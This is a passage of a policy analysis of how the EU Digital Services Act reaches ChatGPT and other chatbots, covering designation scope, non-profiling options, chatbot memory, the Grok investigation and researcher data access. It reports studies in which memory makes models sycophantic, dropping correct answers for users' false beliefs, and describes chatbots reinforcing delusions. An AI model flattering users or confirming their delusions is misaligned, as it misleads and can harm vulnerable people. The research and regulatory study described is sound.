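Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not for its messaging. But this comparison could also help OpenAI, because if Snapchat's private messages fell outside the designation when only its social network qualified, ChatGPT's conversations might fall outside too if only its search qualifies. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January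 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

But messaging was treated separately because the DSA's recitals exclude private messaging services from the definition of an online platform. Those services carry communication between a limited number of people, whereas a ChatGPT user is talking to OpenAI's product. Snapchat and WhatsApp users can also usually tell whether they are sending a private message or viewing public posts, while ChatGPT offers one text box for everything.

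Vermeulen and Lemoine's main argument does not depend on this comparison. Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Even if search is the only designated service, they think the chat function could arguably count as a related system. If so, the assessment would have to cover the man's whole night. The European Commission has left room for this view by announcing that it will gain powers to investigate "any related system" behind the services, "where applicable".

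OpenAI could reply that "related systems" are the ones that help a service run, such as its advertising or moderation. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, so their argument treats chat, the larger part of the product, as secondary to search. Still, chat and search share an interface, a conversation history and a model, and the phrase "related systems" has little use if it does not cover them.

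They also argue that the Commission could examine OpenAI's model under Article 34 even if ordinary conversation were excluded, because the way OpenAI trains the model affects the information that search users receive. If training had made the model sycophantic, its search answers would probably suffer too, and correcting it might also help the man in Ghent. But OpenAI would only have to look for the problem in conversations that involved a search, so it could miss failures that appear after someone has spent five hours talking about their life.

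Lorente and Gardhouse go further and would count the man as a search engine user even though ChatGPT ran no search. A model is trained on much of the internet and stores what it learns as patterns in its parameters. In their view, answering from those patterns serves the same purpose as looking something up in an index. They cite research in which models recalled many facts through fairly simple internal operations that resemble retrieval.

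This argument works better for someone who asks about the symptoms of depression than for the man in Ghent, who wanted comfort. It also requires a loose reading of Article 3(j), since a model answering from its parameters does not search websites. The AI Act recital on which Lorente and Gardhouse rely may even count against them. It treats a chatbot as a way of providing a search engine "to the extent" that the chatbot searches websites, which suggests that it is not providing one when it answers without searching.

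They estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46% of queries, but the figure is hard to trace because the Forbes article they cite has a title about company culture. If the figure is roughly right, the narrow reading would leave out more than half of ChatGPT's use, and that part could well include most of the intimate conversations.

They also argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform. Paying users can create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and offer them to all registered users, which resembles posting on a social network. If the man had spent the night talking to a custom GPT that a stranger had written to act as a devoted friend, he would have been using the platform part of ChatGPT. His ordinary conversation would not count as platform use, because OpenAI does not publish it. There are no public figures for how many Europeans use custom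 GPTs, so outsiders can't tell whether the platform part alone would pass the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse want OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's platform-like risks anyway.

If a court accepted Barata and Hacker's doubts, the DSA would cover neither the man's conversation nor ChatGPT's search answers. The Commission would then have to use another law or ask legislators to change the DSA.

Of these readings, the related-systems argument seems the most persuasive for ordinary conversation. It relies on words already in Article 34 and does not require treating the man as if he were searching for something. Advertising gives the argument some further support. On 24 August 2026, a week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets, which gives it a new reason to keep free users talking. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, the advertisements appear beneath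 answers for users on the free and low-cost Go tiers, and OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation. OpenAI's risk assessment has to cover its advertising, and OpenAI could hardly examine that advertising without looking at the conversations that determine which advertisement appears.

OpenAI will be the first to choose a reading of the law's scope, when it writes its assessment. Its auditor might simply accept that choice, as EY accepted Meta's definition of "undue delay". The Commission could object, but it would have to win the argument about scope before it could address whether OpenAI had studied the risk to people like the man in Ghent. The same argument could affect how much data researchers can request and whether the option without profiling has to cover a chatbot's memory.

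### Grok and the route through X

The law more clearly reaches a chatbot inside a designated service, because it already covers that service. The Commission said in October 2025 that the DSA could apply to AI models integrated into a designated service, Agence Europe reported. An official later told Stieffatre that the Commission regarded ChatGPT as similar to a search engine, but would have reached a different conclusion if it had been part of a social network "as Grok is".

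Grok is a chatbot from the provider of X. X has used it since 2024 to generate text and images and to give users context about posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that people generated and spread on X.

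On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists grounds including illegal content, gender-based violence and "serious negative consequences to physical and mental well-being". The Commission is also examining whether X assessed Grok's functions before launching them and sent the Commission the report, a duty that TikTok had neglected with TikTok Lite. If the Commission proves these failures, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Act, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

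The Commission also extended its older case against X to cover the company's switch to a Grok-based recommender system, as CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) reported. That part of the inquiry concerns which posts people see, so it is closer to the TikTok cases than to an inquiry into what Grok tells users in conversation.

The Grok investigation was still open when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026. By then, X had produced three yearly risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. The article concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

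X's omission closely resembles what OpenAI might do with ordinary conversation, because in both cases the company would be deciding for itself that a prominent part of its product lay outside the assessment. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to define what counts as a related system and stop companies from excluding integrated services at will. Such a decision would help settle ChatGPT's position, although it may come too late for OpenAI's first assessment.

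Vergnolle also criticises how X handled the risks it did assess. X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The Commission faulted AliExpress for ignoring its moderators' workload and could make a similar complaint about X.

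But the investigation may be a limited precedent for mental health harms. The announcement mentions well-being in relation to Grok's functions on X generally, but the harm that prompted the case came from sexualised images. Many of the people in those images may never have used Grok. Investigators can find and count images on a public platform, but they cannot see the private conversations in which a chatbot deepens a user's delusion. A decision against X could establish that a provider must assess its built-in chatbot without giving much guidance on how to measure users' emotional dependence on it.

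The investigation also concerns Grok's deployment "into X". It may therefore not cover people who confide in Grok through its separate app, unless the Commission treats that app as a system related to X.

### Meta AI and Gemini

Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook and Instagram are designated platforms, so under the Commission's reasoning about integrated models, Meta should assess what the assistant does there. WhatsApp is less clear because it was designated for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, whereas chats with Meta AI are private. Meta could argue that these chats fall outside the designated part of WhatsApp, while the Commission could call the assistant a related system.

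Meta AI might also qualify as a platform in its own right. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta began publicly sharing some users' conversations with the chatbot, which arguably meets the requirement that a platform spread users' content to the public. Meta AI would still need enough EU users of its own to enter the top tier separately.

Google Search, with a declared 364 million monthly EU users, has been designated since 2023, and the AI answers it shows are part of that service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's researcher access to study how those answers affect news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Before ChatGPT joined, the search engine category contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, PPC Land reports, so it did not include Gemini, Google's separate chatbot.

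The reasoning for designating ChatGPT could extend to Gemini, which can also search the web, if Gemini has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service in the top tier. Virkkunen said when announcing the designation that the Commission would "not hesitate" to designate others that reach the threshold. Google's latest risk assessments cover unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but its duty to assess them is clearer for a chatbot inside a designated service than for one in a separate app.

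The same person could therefore have different protection depending on which app she uses. If a teenager confides in Meta AI on Instagram, the DSA's heaviest duties apply to that service. If she continues the conversation on WhatsApp, it is doubtful whether Meta has a duty to assess it. If she moves to a companion app that has too few users to be designated and isn't part of a designated service, these duties no longer apply.

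## Turning off personalisation, from Instagram's feed to a chatbot's memory

Where the DSA's heaviest duties apply, Article 38 lets users protect themselves by choosing an option without profiling. On Instagram, this can be a feed of posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. On ChatGPT, it might be a mode without memory. Meta's option on Instagram was hard to find and even harder to keep selected, which is a useful warning for chatbots.

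### The Dutch case against Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court in September 2025 over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, Meta had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages, and the app returned to the profiled feed the next time they opened it.

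On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta over the option to turn off personalisation. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that the court found the option was not "directly and easily accessible" in several parts of the apps, which breached Article 27 of the DSA. The court also found that resetting users' choices was a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 forbids, because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. It gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to reach for users in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

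Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the Dutch election that month (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). After a court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

Before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still planned to contest the finding in full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small downward arrow was too obscure a sign for a menu, and did not rule on the lost features because the group had not made a claim about them.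 Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could bring back the old design.

Checking whether Meta obeyed took months of testing. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that at least 4% of users still had the old design two months after many others had received the new one. Meta was also experimenting by showing users different versions, so a tester who saw the wrong screen could not tell whether the cause was an experiment, a bug or disobedience. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta was complying. A chatbot would be harder to check because a single reply rarely reveals whether the model used a stored memory, whereas anyone can see whether posts are in date order.

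Companies can also make the version without personalisation so poor that people don't want it. EDRi (2026) complained to the Belgian regulator that people who switch off YouTube's profiling get a blank screen and lose their watch history. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, says in its guide *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* that Snapchat's version probably complies with the law but is "as bad an experience as possible". OpenAI could do something similar by deleting a user's old conversations when she switched off memory.

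### Who switches, and what happens to them

The Commission seems not to know how many people use these options. According to Fabbri, in August 2025 it was seeking outside experts to find out, among other things, how often users switch to a non-profiled system. In a poll that the campaign group People v. Big Tech released before the 2024 European elections, 55% of respondents were uncomfortable with behavioural profiling. But people who dislike profiling may still never open the settings.

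Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms. The experiment was about politics, so it doesn't show whether they felt any better. Because the researchers chose the feed for them, the result is better evidence about changing the default than about offering an option that users must find for themselves.

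### Whether a chatbot's answer is a recommendation

Article 38 may not reach much of what ChatGPT does, but it almost certainly covers ranked search results. The DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system that an "online platform" uses to suggest or prioritise information, including in response to a search. Read literally, this definition excludes search engines, and therefore ChatGPT. But Article 38 explicitly names very large search engines, which would be pointless if none of them could have a recommender system. The law firm Freshfields also says that recommender systems determine the order of search results.

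A generated answer is harder to classify. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that when ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm selects which sources to fetch, use and cite, but the user sees one written answer instead of a ranked list. Selecting sources looks like recommending, whereas consoling someone without searching the web does not. On this reading, OpenAI would have to offer a way to choose sources without profiling, but could keep using memory in ordinary conversation. Article 38 also lacks the phrase "related systems", which is the basis of the Commission's best argument for including conversation in the risk assessment.

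OpenAI might even be free to hide the option. The Dutch court relied on Articles 25 and 27, which apply to online platforms. In its YouTube complaint, EDRi argues that Article 38 includes the accessibility rule because it begins "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27". But YouTube is a platform, and a court might not extend the argument to a search engine. Hiding the option would still be a risk for OpenAI, because an option that users cannot find would defeat the purpose of Article 38.

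### What a chatbot could forget

If Article 38 covers conversation, someone must decide which kinds of personalisation to switch off. The hypothetical examples below show information ChatGPT might have about the man in Ghent who lost his job.

| Source of personalisation | Example | What he would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | "Lost his job in May; has two children" | Not having to explain his situation again |
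| Past chats | A summary of last Tuesday's conversation | Continuity from one night to the next |
| Custom instructions | "Be blunt and don't suggest therapy" | Preferences he wrote himself |
| The current conversation | Everything he has typed since 10 p.m. | A conversation that makes sense |

Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's use of persistent memory should count as profiling under EU data protection law, so letting users turn memory off and use "temporary chat" could satisfy Article 38. But she adds that people may reveal their health, work, politics and emotions within a single session, and that the chatbot uses this information in its later answers. She finds it unclear how a non-profiled option would work for such a system.

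The legal definition of profiling makes this problem worse. It includes automated evaluation of someone's health, even if the company doesn't store the data. A chatbot may therefore be profiling a user if it infers from a few messages that he is depressed and adapts its tone. Yet a chatbot that ignored everything except the latest message would be almost useless. A practical compromise would let the chatbot use what someone has said in the current conversation but not what the company has kept from earlier ones. Allowing custom instructions would also be fairly easy to defend, since the user writes them and can read them.

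This compromise would not change long conversations, so turning off memory would not help a user whose conversation becomes harmful after several hours.

### Memory and sycophancy

When memory does affect a conversation, there is good evidence that it can make the model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, taken from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile made from that history.

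| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

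For three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the whole history did. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the facts in it. If so, a company could reduce sycophancy by changing that instruction, without changing the memory. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human reviewers 81.5% of the time, which is good enough to detect large changes but not to confirm small ones.

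Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found another cause, which is relying on extracted memories instead of the full conversation. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, and passed them through three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the full conversation, but between 18.1% and 41.2% when it had only the extracted memories. On science and medicine, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

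Much of the problem came from what the systems saved. They tended to store the user's belief and discard the assistant's objections. In one system, Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral error (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%.

This is worrying for someone with a delusion, who is unlikely to admit a mistake. If he says his colleagues are plotting against him and the chatbot gently disagrees, the memory may store his claim without the disagreement. But the test probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary use. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories per moral question, so the mistaken belief was nearly all the information the model had about the user. A real profile would also contain details such as his job, his dog and his holiday plans.

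The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, also reduced sycophancy without giving up memory, either by saving the assistant's side of the conversation too or by storing a summary instead of isolated facts. Other evidence also suggests that content matters more than quantity. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in the smaller ones. Whether the earlier text leaned towards agreement or correction had a substantially larger effect than length.

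An auditor would therefore learn much more from seeing what ChatGPT's memory stores about a user with a false belief than from knowing that the memory exists. None of these tests used ChatGPT's own memory system, and OpenAI has since replaced the models.

### Memory and attachment

Two large randomised trials offer weaker support than one might expect for the idea that people grow closer to a chatbot that remembers them.

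Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations and how strongly it sought a relationship, for example by expressing emotions or claiming personal experiences. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment, and people who used them were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, than people who used the colder versions.

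Google DeepMind, which develops AI models, ran the other trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some people the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for some it knew their answers to a questionnaire, and for the rest it had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but memory did not affect how close they felt or make them more likely to accept the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

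There were some hints of an effect. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster. Akbulut and colleagues report that in the earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made people see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool. These findings matter because the more someone confides, the more the chatbot has to remember in later conversations. Neither trial can rule out a stronger effect after a year, or in the small group of people who become dependent.

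Deleting a chatbot's memory can also hurt users who are attached to it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on attachment to AI, lists experiencing such a deletion as similar to a breakup. This doesn't show how common the reaction is, but it fits the grief of Replika users whose companions changed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends letting users delete memories, reset the relationship or leave without guilt or emotional pressure. Users can probably bear a reset more easily if they choose it themselves than if the company imposes it overnight.

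### What a safe reply needs to know

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday asks how to find a new home for her cat. The second message could be a warning sign given the first, but if ChatGPT had no access to Monday's conversation, it would reasonably give her the address of an animal shelter.

In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry relevant signs of earlier distress into later conversations. It reported that they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note that someone is suicidal could distort every later conversation with that person.

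Remembering a user's distress also helps only if the chatbot acts on it well. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, ran 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 real people. In two-thirds of them, a language model played a user who had a mental health crisis halfway through 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory. After a crisis or a return to it, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, for instance by urging long-term plans on someone who was still very distressed. In comparable calm stretches, the figure was 2.3%.

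The assistant was clearly unhelpful in only 1.8% of the sessions assessed, but it more often left out support that clinicians expected. When the user did not mention the crisis again, it did so in 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. When the user did return to the subject, the figures fell to 31%, 38% and 67%. It most often failed to follow up or to suggest a plan.

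The assistant had a memory but still relied heavily on the user to raise the subject. Every simulated assistant had a memory, so the study can't show how much worse an assistant without memory would have done. It also can't show how real people would feel if a chatbot asked about last week's self-harm when they wanted help with a spreadsheet.

### A choice or a default

An off switch respects people who don't want a company to keep notes on their private lives. But it protects mental health only if the user notices the problem, and a man whose chatbot confirms his delusion probably won't see its memory as a problem. Users who hide suicidal thoughts in temporary chats may also lose the protection that would help them most.

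Article 38 only requires platforms to offer the option of turning personalisation off, but Article 35 could support a protective default if the risk assessment justified one. The Commission is already asking Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and the proposed EU KIDS Act would add an off switch for addictive features. For adults, the evidence does not yet justify turning off chatbot memory by default, since memory did not increase closeness in the trials and may help in a crisis. The evidence better supports changing what memory stores and making the chatbot act less like a friend. The case for a stricter default may be stronger for children, but neither trial included them.

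OpenAI could also let users switch off the memory that makes conversation more personal, while retaining a short safety note about a recent crisis for a limited time. The user's choice would have to last, because making users select it again for every conversation would repeat the fault that the Dutch court found in Instagram.

But a safety note is an automated judgement about someone's health, so it looks a lot like profiling. OpenAI could argue that Article 38 covers only systems that recommend information, not systems that detect danger. Even if that is right, data protection law gives health data special protection, and OpenAI would need a legal basis for keeping the note and would have to tell users plainly that it exists. Someone who learned that a chatbot had kept a record of her mental health crisis, even with its memory turned off, might never confide in it or anyone else again.

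## Researchers' access to data, from X to private conversations

A company's records of users' distress would also help outside researchers, because these records are some of the best evidence of what happens when troubled people confide in ChatGPT. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to request data from very large services. Researchers have so far used it mainly to study social media, and companies have often made even public posts hard to obtain.

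### Two routes to the data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must provide access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. Article 40(4) covers data that the company does not make public. Only vetted researchers can get it, and they apply to a national Digital Services Coordinator. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would be enough.

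The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how the vetted route has worked since October 2025:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator at home or to the one where the company has its EU base. The application must prove that the whole team belongs to research organisations and is independent of commercial interests. It must also disclose the project's funding, explain why the data are necessary and describe how the team will protect them.
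2. The coordinator in the company's country has 80 working days to decide, although it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access.
3. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create significant risks to security or confidential information. Commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.
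4. If the coordinator rejects those changes, the company can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and keeps the final say.
5. The company provides the data, along with the documentation needed to understand them.

Mediation can add 65 working days to the original 80, so an application could take nearly seven months, not counting the company's request for changes or any court case.

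Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) found that only a few catalogues contained meaningful information. It praised the pornography site XNXX's catalogue, though it was incomplete, and criticised Meta's. A catalogue should reflect the risks in the company's own assessment, so if OpenAI's assessment left out ordinary conversation, its catalogue might too. Researchers can still ask for data that a catalogue omits.

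### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

In a September 2025 survey by the Irish coordinator, 103 researchers planned to make 602 applications for data within a year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*). By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49, some of them about AI features (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day that none had yet led to access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators had still not approved any (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

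Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don’t succeed*. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, their team asked for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish coordinator turned them down on 19 February 2026, after finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. One problem was simply that the documents proving their university jobs were in the wrong language, but they had also not said enough about security or why they needed the data.

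Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and admit they applied before the regulators had published detailed guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start. A team that wanted to read conversations about suicide would have to meet at least as high a standard.

Funding may be another obstacle. Klinger and colleagues warn that applicants must already have money for the project, while funders often won't pay until they know the researchers will get the data. The rules seem a little less strict, since applicants can disclose funding that is still under evaluation. Researchers could still lose a year waiting for both decisions.

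### What X did wrong

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing access to public data under Article 40(12). The rest was for the misleading blue checkmarks that users could buy and a poor advertising repository. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026 as supposed evidence of censorship, which let outsiders read the Commission's reasoning.

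*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains how X made access so difficult. For five months after the duty began, the company had no defined process for assessing applications and accepted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on requests, all part-time. It sometimes asked for more information on one point, then rejected the application on another. Its terms also prohibited scraping, which means using software to collect what a website displays.

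The Commission rejected several of X's reasons for refusing researchers access to data. Researchers seeking public data need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and they may study how people use a service as well as how the company designed it. The Commission also counted psychology as a relevant field. This should help researchers study mental health on very large services, including ChatGPT.

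X's privacy objections were weak because it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month. OpenAI would have a better argument, because it says it does not share users' conversations with advertisers, and because people reasonably expect more privacy in a conversation with a chatbot than in a public post.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that don't prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), officials had since clarified several points for X to follow. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them.

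The plan may give more researchers access without giving them good data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared data from Instagram's and TikTok's research tools with what the apps had shown to controlled test accounts during two elections. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because it excluded accounts with too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. Both companies tended to remove details about their own decisions, such as whether they had made a post less visible.

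In October 2025 the Commission had already preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it burdensome to request public data and often left researchers with partial or unreliable results. In December, the campaign group Democracy Reporting International (2025) urged it to review whether the companies' terms of access were proportionate. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, according to Klinger and colleagues. It seems to have become more welcoming, but a higher acceptance rate does not make the data more complete.

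Bekavac and Palmieri's test worked because they knew what the apps had displayed. Nobody outside OpenAI has a similar record of ChatGPT's responses to users, so researchers would struggle to notice if the company gave them only responses that made it look good.

### The request about Google's AI answers

The closest precedent for a request about a chatbot is AlgorithmWatch's request on 30 October 2025 for internal data on Google's AI answers, called AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read Google's answer. If most people stay on Google, news organisations may lose the visitors who pay for their work.

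AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator for a first assessment. The group was probably still waiting for access in September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine reported that it already had access, but Weller's remark came twelve days after their report. In February 2024, AlgorithmWatch had also submitted a request about chatbots and the European elections, then waited 20 months for the detailed rules.

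Its question about Google suits Article 40(4) well because Google can answer it with click counts, without revealing what any individual searched for. Such counts can show that someone did not visit a newspaper's website, but not whether a chatbot's reply comforted or frightened them.

### When almost nothing is public

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that from January 2027, Article 40(12) will give researchers a right to access whatever is public on ChatGPT's interface. That includes very little about mental health. Researchers could study the descriptions of custom GPTs or conversations that users chose to publish, but people who publish a conversation are unlikely to be typical of those who confide in a chatbot. Most useful requests would have to be made under Article 40(4), and they could run into the dispute over whether ChatGPT's designation covers ordinary conversation.

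Privacy is a serious problem here. If OpenAI removed the name of the man in Ghent from his five-hour conversation, the transcript would still show when he lost his job, how many children he has and what he said about his family. A neighbour might recognise him, as might his wife, who could also recognise herself and never agreed to OpenAI's terms or to the research.

EU law does not rule out sharing such material. The delegated regulation treats a reasoned request as a legal obligation on the company and provides the legal basis the company needs to share health data. Researchers also need their own legal basis and must show that they have assessed the risks to the people whose data they request.

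Anonymising conversations may be harder than anonymising searches. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google to share search data with competitors, and the Commission has extended this to AI chatbots. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes how the Commission changed the method of anonymising queries, replacing a test of how common a query is with tests of its length and the entities it mentions, such as people or places. The article calls this an improvement but finds that weaknesses remain. A similar length limit would probably remove the long conversations in which ChatGPT's safeguards are most likely to fail.

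Researchers could work with conversations in at least five ways, each with different blind spots.

| Form of access | A question it could answer | A question it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | How many teenagers in each country show signs of suicidal planning? | Did ChatGPT's replies help them? |
| Privacy-preserving summaries | Which problems do people most often discuss late at night? | At what point did ChatGPT start to agree with one man's delusion? |
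| Secure rooms | Do replies to hopeless users get worse after several hours? | How were those users a month later? |
| Conversations donated by users | Do people who confide in ChatGPT more go on to see friends less? | How common is this among all users? |
| Experiments inside the company | Does a change to memory make users less dependent? | Would they be better off without a chatbot? |

Aggregate statistics are the safest for users and the easiest for OpenAI to provide, since it has already estimated how many of its users show signs of distress. It could add the missing breakdowns by country and age. In a country with 200,000 weekly users, 0.15% of them would be 300 people, which is enough for a national figure. But if OpenAI divided those 300 by age, sex and region, some groups might contain only two or three people, and it would have to withhold those figures.

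The numbers would also depend on how OpenAI detects distress. Researchers would need the definitions, error rates and a record of changes, and the delegated regulation says that companies should supply codebooks and changelogs with their data. Annabell (2026) warns in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data" and that platforms exploit this by offering predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised data. OpenAI could do the same and present its totals as all researchers need.

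A language model can produce privacy-preserving summaries by describing each conversation without names and sorting the descriptions into groups. Researchers see only the groups with enough people to hide any individual. Anthropic uses such a system, called Clio, to study how people use its chatbot Claude. This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to count. But it may hide rare ones, because a group of three people with the same unusual delusion would be too small to show. A model that failed to recognise a delusion during the conversation might also miss it when summarising.

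A secure room, which can be a protected computer system, lets researchers read or analyse the data without taking a copy away. The delegated regulation requires individual logins, records of who looked at what, and enough computing power for the project. A secure room is probably the best way to find out how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations, since clinicians could follow one from beginning to end. Strangers would still read some of the most private things users have written. A coordinator could reduce the intrusion by approving a small random sample and having software remove identifying details first.

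Users can also donate their own conversations. Data protection law entitles them to a copy of their data, so researchers need neither OpenAI's permission nor a coordinator's approval. A major advantage is that donors can also answer questionnaires about their sleep, friendships and mood, so researchers can link the conversations to how the donors are doing. Klinger and colleagues recommend using donations mainly to check the data that companies provide.

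But people choose whether to donate their conversations, and someone whose chatbot has convinced him that he is being watched is unlikely to send his transcripts to a university. Rare problems would also be hard to find. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a week of conversations from 1,000 typical donors would include, on average, fewer than one such person.

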